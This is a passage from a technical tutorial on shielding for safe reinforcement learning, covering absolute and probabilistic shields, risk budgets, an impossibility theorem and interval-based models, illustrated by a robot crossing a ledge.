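To prove strong permissiveness, suppose the shield blocks an action that the policy has chosen. Then at least one possible outcome of that action is a bad state or a state that the algorithm removed. The algorithm removes a state only if every action there could lead to a bad state or to one that it removed in an earlier round. Whatever the robot does next, the opponent can therefore choose outcomes removed in earlier and earlier rounds until the robot reaches a bad state. Such a run has finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the original policy was not safe.

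Both proofs work because, under absolute safety, the shield can check each action separately. A policy is unsafe if it allows even one possible fall, whatever it does on other runs. With a bound on the probability of a fall, such as 0.05, the risks on different runs add up, and an action may be acceptable only if the policy takes little risk elsewhere.

How permissive a shield is depends on its model, as Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) point out for grid-based shields in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. In the wall example, a shield with the unsplit cell from 0.5 to 1.0 m blocks Advance throughout the cell, even though the action is safe from four fifths of it. The shield leaves a policy alone only if the policy is safe in the model, so coarse cells make it interfere more often than necessary.

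### Why the table doesn't matter for safety

Neither proof uses the Q-values, so the shield keeps the robot on the ledge from falling even if its table is untrained and full of zeros, or if its designer got the sign of the penalty wrong and trained it to seek out the edge. The robot can also explore without falling if it picks its random actions from the allowed ones. The exploring robot that fell about once in 160 crossings would never fall with the shield on.

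However, the shield doesn't ensure that the robot reaches its goal. Suppose the robot also has a Wait action, which leaves it where it is. Wait is safe in all six cells, so the shield always allows it, and a robot whose Q-table gives Wait the highest value in N1 stays there forever.

Wait also lets the robot stay safely in N2 when the crate is in place, so the algorithm no longer removes any cells, and an absolute shield exists from N1. The shield allows Forward in F1 because neither F2 nor N2 is dangerous. But a robot that slips into N2 can only Wait there, so it never leaves. This happens in one of ten crossings, even with the best possible table.

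An engineer can rule out such traps by adding a deadline to the safety property. Without the crate, a deadline of six actions works, because the safe policy never takes more. With the crate, the algorithm would correctly report that no shield can guarantee arrival.

The proofs also assume that the environment behaves as the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won as soon as the environment does something the model rules out, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. After that, their shield allows every action, so a robot needs a separate monitor to detect that the model is wrong.

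### Experiments with and without a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on both Q-tables and deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network.

| Environment | Learner | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two grid worlds | Q-table | Penalties for violations | No violations, usually faster learning |
| Simulated car driving around a block | Deep Q-network | Still crashing at the end of training | No crashes, faster learning |
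| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Deep Q-network | Similar score | Similar score, no violations |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a close relative | Reached an optimal policy | Reached an optimal policy much sooner |

In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting a wall. The 9 × 9 grid also had four bombs, and the robot could stay on a bomb for at most two consecutive steps. The 15 × 9 grid had a moving opponent. Each shield took at most 2 seconds to compute. The only information the car's shield needed was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away.

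The theorem predicts the absence of violations, especially in the grid worlds, where the model matched the environment exactly. The effect on learning is more informative. The shielded robots probably learned faster partly because they didn't waste training time on failures. But in the grid worlds, the shielded robot could also update up to four table entries after a single step, so the shield may not account for all of the improvement.

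The shield worked better than a large penalty for unsafe actions. In the 9 × 9 grid, the shielded robot reached the maximum reward, while an unshielded robot with the penalty never did.

Shields can also catch dangers that testing misses. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues selected the five best of more than 250 neural network controllers for a simple navigation task. None collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs for which each could collide. With a shield, none collided, and the shield overrode only 5% to 11% of the actions. However, it had to check every decision, which caused an overhead of 31 to 40 times.

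A Q-table robot avoids most of that overhead because its engineer can compute the shield in advance and store one bit for each state and action. For a million states and five actions, this takes 625 kilobytes, compared with 40 megabytes for the table itself. If the shield depends only on the current state, the engineer can instead write a very low value into every blocked entry of the finished table. The result is an ordinary Q-table that a model checker can verify.

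### Which entry receives the update

Suppose the Q-table proposes Forward in N3 and a post-posed shield replaces it with Away. The robot moves to F3, receives a penalty of 1, and needs one more action from there. Q-learning can update the entry for Away as usual, because the robot took that action, but what should happen to the entry for Forward?

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists the options that researchers use. With costs as before, where lower is better, they have these effects in N3:

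| Update for Forward | Cost that its entry approaches | Greedy choice without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | Its starting value, often 0 | Forward |
| The outcome of Away | 2 | A tie |
| The outcome of Away plus a penalty of 5 | 7 | Away |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning from the action the robot executed. Updating Forward's value with the outcome of Away is also harmless while the shield is on, because proposing Forward in N3 results in Away. But a table trained this way contains no information about the drop.

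If blocked entries receive no updates, they can distort the rest of the table. The Q-learning update uses the best entry in the next state, and that may be a blocked one. The true cost from F2 is 2.1 when the robot always moves away from the edge. If Forward in N3 still has its starting value of 0, a slip into N3 looks free, and the entry for F2 approaches 1.9. The robot would then be drawn towards states with many blocked actions. The solution is to take the maximum over allowed actions only:

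Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_{b ∈ allowed(s′)} Q(s′, b) ]

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses this kind of update to train a Q-table for a simulated aircraft, for the same reason.

### What convergence means under a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues observe that the environment and the shield together form another MDP without the unsafe actions. If Q-learning meets its usual conditions in this MDP, it converges to the MDP's optimal Q-table. Because the shield blocks no safe policy, the resulting policy is the best of all policies that are safe in the model.

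A preemptive shield also removes the conflict between convergence and safe training. The robot only has to try the allowed actions infinitely often, so it can meet the theorem's condition without ever falling.

The argument also requires the learner's state to include any memory the shield keeps. In the water tank, the right decision at a given water level depends on how long ago the valve changed, so a table indexed only by water level breaks the Markov assumption. If a post-posed shield picks replacement actions at random, their probabilities must also stay fixed, or the learner's environment keeps changing.

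*RECREG* (2026) extends the convergence result to a shield that changes during training. The learner's update differs from the correct one only where the current shield misclassifies an action. Under the paper's assumptions, Q-learning still converges to the safe optimum with probability 1.

### Removing the shield after training

A robot trained under a shield may be very dangerous without it. On the ledge, suppose every entry starts at 0 and blocked entries receive no updates. Because the shield prevents every experience from which the robot could learn about the drop, Forward still has a cost of 0 in every near cell after training, while Away has a positive cost. If somebody switches off the shield, a robot following the greedy policy goes forward along the edge and falls with probability 0.271.

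Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, even if the learner was penalized for each unsafe action it proposed. Penalties make the learner less likely to propose unsafe actions but don't guarantee that the final policy excludes them.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured the effect in a two-player version of the game Snake. Its shields look only a limited number of steps ahead and allow a small risk, so they don't exclude every unsafe action, but the learner faces the same problem. In one experiment, deep Q-learners trained under different conditions and then played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

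| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four learners did about equally well. Without it, the learner that had never had a shield won the most games. Penalties for blocked actions closed less than half of this gap. The paper suggests that the penalties come too early, before any collision happens, so the learner may find it hard to connect the two. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) objects to such penalties more generally, because they mix a fixed fact, whether an action is permissible, with rewards that vary by chance.

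A simpler Q-learner in the same paper on Snake won 96 of 100 games after training with a shield, against 54 after training without one. This comparison probably overstates the shield's benefit. The learner's only input was the distance to the next apple, so it could not have learned to avoid the other snake.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes fading out the shield when people want to remove it eventually. The shield intervenes with a probability that falls over time, so the learner gradually experiences the consequences of unsafe actions. This gives up absolute safety during the transition. The paper suggests the method for situations where entering a bad state is unfortunate but not critical, so it is unsuitable for robots working near most ledges.

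Adding a shield only after training is safe but can reduce performance, as Brorholt and colleagues found in their car-following task. When the shield blocks an unsafe action that the policy relies on, the robot can end up in situations that the rest of the policy was not designed to handle.

### Safety properties that change while the robot runs

Solving the safety game requires the full safety property in advance, but a robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes. Running the algorithm again after each discovery takes time. Preparing a shield for every combination of obstacles is impossible, because 400 cells that might each contain an obstacle give 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations.

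Corsi, Mallik and colleagues instead compute one shield for each possible obstacle before the robot starts, so 400 cells need only 400 shields. When the robot discovers several obstacles, the program combines their shields by keeping only the actions that all of them allow. This may leave some states with no actions, so the program then runs the removal loop again on what remains.

The crate on the ledge shows why the loop is necessary. The shield for the edge allows only Away in the near cells, and the shield for the crate forbids only Away in N2. Each shield works alone, but they have no action in common in N2. The loop therefore removes N2, then F1, then N1, as before. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues prove that this method gives the same shield as a fresh computation. It is usually faster because the separate shields have already excluded many actions.

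A new shield is useless if it doesn't cover the robot's current state. If the robot is already in F1 when it learns about the crate, it can no longer avoid the risk. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues solve this problem for a robot with a limited sensor range by treating everything beyond that range as an obstacle. Each shield then guarantees that the robot can stay within the area it has already seen. If the next shield doesn't cover the robot's current state, the robot keeps using the old one until a later shield covers the state it is in.

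The proof requires all obstacles to be stationary. It covers a crate that was there from the start, hidden from view, but not one that somebody puts down while the robot is crossing.

In simulations of a small vehicle, preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Adapting them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing them from scratch. The vehicle never hit an obstacle. It chose an action every 0.1 seconds of simulated time, so a physical version would often have to move before its new shield was ready. It could probably use the old shield until then, since the area that shield covers stays safe as long as the obstacles don't move.

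The vehicle also sometimes got stuck. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues describe this as a known issue in shielding and leave it for future work.

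## Shields that allow a limited probability of harm

With the crate between N2 and F2, no absolute shield exists for the crossing, and the robot falls with probability 0.01 even under the safest policy. If the owner can accept one fall in 20 crossings, the robot needs a shield that enforces P≤0.05(◇ bad) instead of G ¬bad.

To build one, an engineer first has a model checker compute m(s), the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from state s. The risk of an action is then the probability of harm if the robot takes it once and follows the safest policy afterwards:

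R(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′)

On the ledge, the risks in the near lane are as follows.

| | N1: Forward / Away | N2: Forward / Away | N3: Forward / Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the crate | 0.1 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 |
| With the crate | 0.19 / 0.01 | 0.1 / not available | 0.1 / 0 |

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed the δ-shield, which allows action a in state s if

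δ · R(s, a) ≤ m(s)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. In N1 with the crate, it allows Forward if δ is at most 0.01/0.19, or about 0.053. The shield never blocks the safest action, so the robot always has something it can do.

If the safest action carries no risk, every δ above 0 blocks every action that carries any risk. On the ledge without the crate, the δ-shield is therefore identical to the absolute shield. Heck and colleagues also use an additive version, which allows an action if its extra risk, R(s, a) − m(s), is at most δ.

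Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man and on service robots in a warehouse. In both, the learner shares its surroundings with other moving agents. They recorded how often these agents moved in each direction and used the frequencies as probabilities. The safety model included the positions of the learner and the other agents but left out the rewards, which made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model. With the shield, the learner needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes, performed better and committed fewer violations, but the shield gave no bound on the probability of violations.

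### Why a local test does not bound the total risk

Suppose the limit is 0.1 per crossing on the ledge without the crate, and the engineer installs an additive shield with δ = 0.1. Forward has an extra risk of exactly 0.1 in each near cell, so the shield allows it in all three. A robot that goes forward all the way falls with probability 0.271.

Each of the three checks was correct on its own terms. Going forward in N1 does lead to a total risk of only 0.1 if the robot follows the safest policy from then on, but this robot doesn't. Its total risk is

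m(start) + Σ (probability of reaching the choice) · (extra risk of the choice)

where the sum covers every choice on every possible run. Here this gives 0 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.271.

The formula also guarantees that a robot making at most k choices under the additive shield has a total risk of at most m(start) + kδ. A crossing involves at most three choices in the near lane, so δ = 0.033 would keep the total below 0.1. But with this δ, the shield blocks Forward in every near cell, even for a robot that would go forward once in N1 and then move away from the edge, with a total risk of exactly 0.1.

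For Jansen and colleagues' multiplicative version, the corresponding bound after k steps is m(start)/δᵏ, because each step can multiply the lowest achievable risk by up to 1/δ. With δ = 0.5, the bound after ten steps is 1,024 times m(start).

A single allowed action can also push the risk over the limit. With the crate in place and both the limit and δ set to 0.05, the δ-shield allows Forward in N1, and the risk is then at least 0.19 whatever the robot does next. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit and every δ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model where this happens, and another where the δ-shield blocks an action even though no policy can exceed the limit.

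One remedy is for the shield to record the risks taken so far. On the ledge without the crate, with a limit of 0.1, a robot that goes forward in N1 has used the full limit, so the shield permits only Away after that. If the robot starts with Away, even the riskiest continuation has a fall probability of 0.028, so the shield can permit every later action. For robots that don't choose at random, this shield keeps every policy within the limit and never changes a policy that was already within it.

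### The impossibility theorem

Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield, even one that keeps a record, has both strong safety and strong permissiveness. The safety game provides both guarantees when the limit is 0.

Their proof needs only five states: a start, a left room, a right room, a goal and a bad state. From the start, the robot enters either room with probability 0.5. Each room offers two actions, which we can call Exit and Jump. Exit always leads to the goal, and Jump always leads to the bad state. The limit on the probability of reaching the bad state is 0.5.

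| Left room | Right room | Probability of harm | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Exit | 0 | yes |
| Jump | Exit | 0.5 | yes |
| Exit | Jump | 0.5 | yes |
| Jump | Jump | 1 | no |

Suppose some shield had both guarantees.

1. Run it with the policy that jumps in both rooms. By strong safety, the shield must change the action in at least one room. Say it is the left one.
2. The shield's input at that moment is the run so far, from the start to the left room, and the proposed action, Jump.
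3. Now run the shield with the policy that jumps only in the left room. When the robot enters that room, the input is exactly the same, so the shield changes the action again.
4. But this policy was within the limit, so the shield violates strong permissiveness.

If the shield changes the action in the right room instead, the same argument applies to the policy that jumps only there.

Adjusting the first step makes the construction work for other limits. For a limit of 0.1, the robot can enter each room with probability 0.05, go straight to the bad state with probability 0.05, and otherwise reach the goal. Jumping in one room gives a total risk of 0.1, and jumping in both gives 0.15.

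A longer memory doesn't help, because the missing information is what the policy would have done in the room the robot didn't enter. Absolute safety doesn't depend on this information.

The theorem applies to shields that receive only the policy's proposals during the run. With a finished Q-table, an engineer could instead read the whole policy beforehand and compute its total risk by model checking. The engineer could then run the table unshielded if the risk is within the limit, and otherwise replace it with the safest policy. This procedure has both guarantees, but it is crude because it discards a whole table even when the risk is only slightly over the limit. During learning, the engineer would also have to repeat the check whenever an update changed the greedy policy.

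### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues define two shields that each keep one of the strong guarantees and weaken the other.

The optimistic shield adds up the extra risks along the current run, weighted as in the formula for total risk, and treats the policy as making the safest choices in all other runs. It allows an action if m(start) plus this sum stays within the limit. The sum over one run can't exceed the sum over all runs, so the shield never changes a policy that is within the limit. However, in the five-state model it allows a jump in both rooms, which makes harm certain.

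The same thing happens on the ledge with the table that takes Forward only in N3. Its two bad runs have probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001. If the limit is 0.0095, the optimistic shield allows Forward in N3 on both runs, because neither probability exceeds the limit, although their sum of 0.01 does. The shield guarantees only weak safety, which means that some safe policy could have made the same choices on the run so far.

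The pessimistic shield starts from the highest risk any policy could have and subtracts from it each time the robot makes a choice that rules out some of that risk. It allows risky actions only once the remainder is within the limit. The highest risk on the ledge without the crate is 0.271. Taking Away in N1 reduces the remainder to 0.028, which is within a limit of 0.05, so the shield allows every action afterwards.

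With a limit of 0.1, the pessimistic shield blocks Forward in N1 because the robot might go forward again later. It does this even if the robot's policy would then move away, for a total risk of exactly 0.1. This shield has strong safety but only weak permissiveness, which means it interferes only if some unsafe policy could have made the same choices so far.

A saturated shield has strong safety but would lose it if it allowed any other policy. In the five-state model, one saturated shield allows a jump only in the left room, and another allows it only in the right room. For policies that choose at random, a third could allow a jump with probability up to 0.3 in the left room and 0.7 in the right. Saturated shields exist for every model that has a safe policy, but someone has to decide which safe policies to exclude.

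| Shield | Safety | Permissiveness |
|---|---|---|
| δ-shield | not even weak safety in general | not even weak permissiveness in general |
| Optimistic | weak | strong |
| Pessimistic | strong | weak |
| Saturated | strong | as much as strong safety permits, but not unique |

A sensible way to choose which actions to allow is to favour those that the robot proposes. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the robot's proposals. For each entry, the program expands the shield to allow the proposed action in the situation where the robot proposed it. It then computes the highest risk of any policy that the expanded shield would allow, and keeps the addition only if this risk is within the permitted bound. Every shield along the way has strong safety, and in the limit the process leads to a saturated shield. The order of the log matters,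 because early additions can raise the risk so much that more useful later ones would exceed the bound.

The robot can also start without a log. In the online version, it uses only the safest actions in its first episode, and the program updates the shield with the robot's proposals after each episode. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe. In the five-state model, the robot would get permission to jump as soon as it proposed to, whichever room it had entered, so harm would again be certain.

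### How the shields compare in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a battery-powered device that must serve requests, and two drone delivery tasks. These selected results are for controllers trained only for reward. Each entry gives the probability of harm and, in brackets, the share of actions the shield allowed.

| Task and limit | No shield | Absolute shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
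|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) |
| Battery, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.050 (85%) |
| Small drone task, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (66%) |
| Large drone task, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.200 (74%) |

The additive shield often had the same effect as an absolute shield or no shield. In the large drone task it was the best of the four, staying within the limit while allowing 92% of actions. But an engineer can confirm that it stays within the limit only by checking the controller and shield together afterwards, whereas the shield built from a log keeps every controller within the limit.

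The pessimistic shield was almost as strict as the absolute one in every task. The optimistic shield blocked few actions and often let the probability of harm exceed the limit. When it was used with a controller that picked random actions in the corridor, the probability of harm was 0.73, while the limit was 0.05.

Some of the measured risks may be too low. In the battery task with a limit of 0.05, the optimistic shield blocked nothing, yet its measured risk was 0.161, compared with 0.479 for the unshielded controller. This is probably because Heck and colleagues tested the shield in simulated episodes of 50 steps, whereas the 0.479 was computed by a model checker and includes harm at any later time. They simulated the online shield in the same way, so its measured risks may also be too low, although its theorem still bounds the true risk.

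The online shield needs no log, and in most cases this made it only slightly stricter. In the small drone task with a limit of 0.2, however, it allowed 54% of actions instead of 66%. At its slowest in the main comparison, it handled about 700 decisions per second, including the simulation. None of the constructed shields used more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

A shield without memory would be the most convenient for a Q-table robot, because it needs only one bit for each state and action. On the ledge without the crate, with a limit of 0.1, such a shield can allow Forward in N1 only, or in N2 and N3 only. Allowing it in N1 and N3 would already give a risk of 0.109. In the corridor, with the same limit, leaving out the memory cut the share of allowed actions from 20% to 2%. But in the battery task, with a limit of 0.2, the memoryless shield allowed slightly more actions than the one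 with memory (92% against 91%). The memoryless shield needs less data, because a decision about one run applies to every other run that reaches the same state.

### Giving the robot a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the remaining risk part of the robot's state. The robot is then in a pair (s, q), where the budget q is the highest probability of harm it may still incur from s onwards. It starts with the overall limit as its budget. With each action a, the robot also chooses a budget b(s′) for every state s′ that could come next. The shield requires that

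Σ P(s, a, s′) · b(s′) ≤ q and b(s′) ≥ m(s′)

The first condition requires that the next budgets not exceed the current one on average. The second requires that a budget not be lower than the lowest risk any policy could achieve. The bad state always has a budget of 1.

With the crate in place and a limit of 0.02, the robot can't go forward in N1, because the chance of falling immediately requires a budget of at least 0.1. It takes Away and arrives in F1 with a budget of 0.02. From there it reaches F2 with probability 0.9 or slips into N2 with probability 0.1, and it must set beforehand how much risk to allow in each case.

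| Plan for N3 | Budget for F2 | Budget for N2 | Budget required in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Away | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Forward only if it came through F2 without passing N2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.019 |
| Forward only if it came through N2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Always Forward | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.028 |

The shield allows any of the first three plans. It rules out the last one before the robot leaves F1.

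Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove by induction that every policy that obeys the budgets stays within the overall limit. A robot that hasn't reached the bad state has no risk of being there within zero steps, so its budget covers that risk. If every budget covers the risk of harm within n steps, then the risk within n + 1 steps is at most the average of the next budgets, which the first condition keeps at or below q.

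They also prove that the best policy under the shield is close to the best of all safe policies. The gap depends on how accurately the program has computed m(s). The program has to use an upper bound on m(s), because if the values are too low, the shield could allow a risk limit that the robot can't meet.

Every policy under the shield is safe, and any safe policy can run unchanged if the robot sets each budget to the policy's actual risk from that point. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the robot now tells the shield how it will divide its allowed risk, and a shield as Heck and colleagues define it does not receive that information. In the five-state model, a jump in a room requires a budget of 1, and the two rooms' budgets may average at most 0.5. At the start, the robot must therefore assign its whole allowance to one room or divide it between them.

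An ordinary Q-table doesn't contain budgets. If a finished table's risk is within the limit, the engineer can take the budgets from the model checker, which computes the exact risk x(s) in every state. A robot that is still learning has to learn to assign budgets too, which makes the table much larger. With ten budget levels and two possible next states, a table with a million states and five actions grows from 5 million entries to as many as 5 billion, or from 40 megabytes to 40 gigabytes.

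Other recent shields use related budgets. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also stores a remaining safety budget in the state, and each of its actions combines a control action with an inference from past observations. *ProSh* (2025) uses budgets without a known model, but its guarantees are only approximate. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves an approximate form of permissiveness. This means that if the lowest achievable risk is strictly below the limit, a robot with the shield can behave almost exactly like any given safe policy. The proof mixes in a safe fallback policy with small probability ε, which lowers the total risk enough to offset small errors in the budgets.

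### Computing a shield while the robot runs

All of these shields require m(s), which can take too long to compute in advance for every state in a large environment. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) compute risks only for the situations the robot is about to face. Their example is a service robot that moves through corridors and has to choose a direction only at corners and crossings, so the program can prepare for the next choice while the robot is in a corridor. Other robots move during that time, so the program has to consider every position they might be in when the robot makes its choice. For each case, it builds a small MDP of the near future, computes the risk of each available route, and blocks the routes that are too risky compared with the safest one.

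The extended version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the method's limits. The computing time has no upper bound, so the robot may reach a crossing before the shield is ready and then needs a safe way to wait. If the robot has to choose at almost every step, there is hardly any time to compute the shield, and the otherwise small MDPs become large.

The calculation also covers only the next k steps, so the robot can reach a place where every option is dangerous. The paper recommends making k larger than the number of steps between neighbouring crossings. Even then, the threshold limits only the risk of each choice and does not limit the total risk.

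### A toolchain for grid worlds

The work of building a model and connecting the shield to a learning program has kept many people from using shields. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) try to make this easier in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Their Python library TempestPy computes shields with a tool based on Storm and connects them to Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning. Their MiniGridSafe extension adds slippery tiles and moving opponents to MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds, and automatically writes a model of each grid world in PRISM's input language.

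The shield allows an action if R(s, a) is at most a fixed threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, it allows the least risky ones. With the crate on the ledge and a threshold of 0.005, the robot in N1 would still take Away, which has a risk of 0.01.

Pranger and Könighofer trained neural network policies, with five runs for each setting. In a grid with a slippery cliff beside lava, the robot slipped with probability 0.1. They compared shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 to training without a shield. With either shield, the robot soon earned high rewards and rarely fell into the lava. Without one, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

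In a second grid, the robot had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shield used a threshold of 0 and assumed that the opponent would make the worst possible moves for the robot. The shielded robot quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent effectively.

The paper states that the shield provably enforces the specified safety threshold. If the threshold is above 0, this is true of each action's risk but not of the total risk over a run. On the ledge without the crate, a threshold of 0.1 allows the same three forward moves as the additive shield, with a total risk of 0.271. The bound of m(start) + kδ applies here too. For a run of up to 50 actions in a grid where the safest policy has no risk, a threshold of 0.01 guarantees only that the total risk is at most 0.5, while a threshold of 0.001 lowers the bound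 to 0.05. The actual risk may be much lower.

The tool stores every state individually, so it works only for small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods for larger ones. MiniGridSafe generates the model from the same definition as the environment, so both have identical slip probabilities, whereas those for a robot on a real floor have to be measured.

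## Guarantees when the model is estimated from data

Every ledge calculation so far has assumed a slip probability of exactly 0.1. On a real floor, an engineer has to estimate this number from measurements, and the estimate will be slightly off. To allow for the error, the engineer can find the range of slip probabilities that fit the measurements and prove the property for the whole range.

### From counts to intervals

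Suppose the robot takes 50 steps forward and slips on 5 of them. The estimated slip probability is 0.1, but 5 slips would also be unsurprising if the true probability were 0.07 or 0.15. A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true probability. Its lower end, 0.033, is the slip probability at which the robot would have a 2.5% chance of slipping 5 or more times. Its upper end, 0.218, is the probability at which the robot would have a 2.5% chance of slipping 5 or fewer times.

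*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the general formula. If an outcome occurs k times in n tries and the interval may miss the true probability with probability at most τ, its ends are

lower = B⁻¹(τ/2; k, n − k + 1) and upper = B⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k)

where B⁻¹(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a share q of its probability. The lower end is 0 if the outcome never occurred, and the upper end is 1 if it occurred every time.

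### The worst case over the intervals

With an interval for each transition probability, the model becomes a robust MDP, like the one for merged cells in the wall example. One can think of it as a game in which the robot chooses the actions and an adversary chooses the probabilities. The adversary can pick any values inside the intervals, as long as the probabilities of all outcomes of an action add up to 1. For a fixed table, the highest risk that the adversary can cause satisfies

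x(s) = max_μ Σ μ(s′) · x(s′)

where μ ranges over the distributions that the intervals allow for the action π(s).

This example uses the ledge table with Away in N1 and N2 and Forward in N3, and assumes that the slip probability is the same in every cell. With 5 slips in 50 steps, the adversary sets the slip probability in N3 to 0.218, which is also the risk there. In F2, a slip leads to N3 and the other outcome carries no risk, so the adversary chooses 0.218 again and the risk is 0.218² ≈ 0.048. In F1, both outcomes have this risk, so the adversary's choice makes no difference. The robot starts in N1 and moves to F1, so its worst-case fall probability is also 0.048.

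| Slips | Interval for the slip probability | Worst-case fall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 50 steps | 0.033 to 0.218 | 0.048 |
| 50 in 500 steps | 0.075 to 0.130 | 0.017 |
| 500 in 5,000 steps | 0.092 to 0.109 | 0.012 |

The true fall probability is 0.01 in all three cases. Fifty steps are just enough to show P≤0.05(◇ bad), but showing that the probability is at most 0.02 takes more data.

When an action has more than two outcomes, the adversary first gives each outcome its lowest allowed probability, then adds what is left to the most dangerous outcomes first. Suppose an action leads to a safe state with probability 0.6 to 0.9, a risky state with probability 0.05 to 0.3, and a fall with probability 0.01 to 0.1, and the risky state has a risk of 0.2. The lowest probabilities add up to 0.66, which leaves 0.34. The adversary uses this to raise the fall probability to 0.1 and the probability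 of the risky state to 0.3, so the worst-case risk is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16.

Assuming that all cells are equally slippery saves a lot of data and lets the engineer measure slips in the far lane, where they do no harm. Estimating the fall probability as precisely by counting falls would take about 12,000 crossings, or 49,000 actions, and the robot would fall about 120 times. Without the assumption, each cell needs its own measurements. If the 50 steps are spread evenly over the five cells where a slip matters, with 1 slip in 10 steps in each, the interval for each cell is 0.003 to 0.445 and the bound rises to 0.198.

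### What the confidence level means

A 95% confidence level describes the method rather than any particular interval. If many engineers each recorded 50 steps on the same floor, on average at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true slip probability. An engineer who gets the interval from 0.033 to 0.218 can't conclude that it contains the true value with probability 0.95 without a further assumption about how slippery floors usually are.

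The confidence level is also separate from the fall probability. The bound of 0.048 limits how often the robot falls if the interval is correct. If the interval is wrong, the bound may be wrong on every crossing, because it is always computed from the same 50 steps. If a company deploys only tables with a bound of at most 0.05, the chance that it deploys a table and the robot then falls on its first crossing is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The first term is for a wrong interval, and the second is for a fall when the interval is correct.

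The method also assumes that the steps are independent and that their number is fixed in advance. An engineer who keeps adding steps until the bound looks good enough no longer has 95% confidence. The interval describes the floor as it was during the measurements and doesn't account for later changes.

A proof about a robust MDP holds only if all its intervals are correct at once. If there are ψ intervals and each misses with probability at most τ, the probability that at least one misses is at most ψτ. The ledge with separate slip probabilities has five intervals, so each needs 99% confidence to give 95% overall. Even if each cell had 5 slips in 50 steps, the upper ends would then be 0.258 instead of 0.218, and the bound would be 0.067.

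The number of tries needed for each action in each state grows slowly with the size of the model. With a million states, five actions and five possible outcomes per action, there are 25 million intervals. By Hoeffding's inequality (discussed below), keeping them as narrow as a single 95% interval takes about 5.6 times as many tries of each action in each state. The bigger problem is that there are five million combinations of state and action to try.

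### Transitions that nobody has seen

Suppose Away sends the robot over the edge 5% of the time, but the engineer doesn't know this. In 20 trials of Away, the robot has a 36% chance of never falling (0.95²⁰). If it never falls and the engineer therefore models Away as always safe, a model checker will prove that the robot never falls under the policy with Away in every near cell, even though the actual fall probability is about 0.06 per crossing.

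More trials make such an error less likely but never rule it out. After 20 trials without a fall, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the fall probability is 0 to 0.168, and after 3,688 its upper end is still 0.001. A proof of G ¬bad requires the probability to be exactly 0, which no finite number of trials can establish.

This problem disappears if the engineer knows the graph of the MDP, meaning which transitions are possible. Knowing the graph also fixes the error from the air hockey method, where the model left out the drop because the robot happened not to slip in N3. If the graph includes a transition from N3 to the bad state, ten tries of Forward without a fall give an interval of 0 to 0.308 for the risk of falling, instead of a risk of 0.

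Without the graph, the usual remedy is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability p_min. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds up the lower ends of the intervals for all outcomes that have occurred. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, less than p_min remains for any other outcome, so no other outcome is possible, at the chosen confidence. For Away, where every trial has the same outcome, the required number of trials is as follows.

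| Assumed minimum probability | Trials of Away without a fall |
|---|---|
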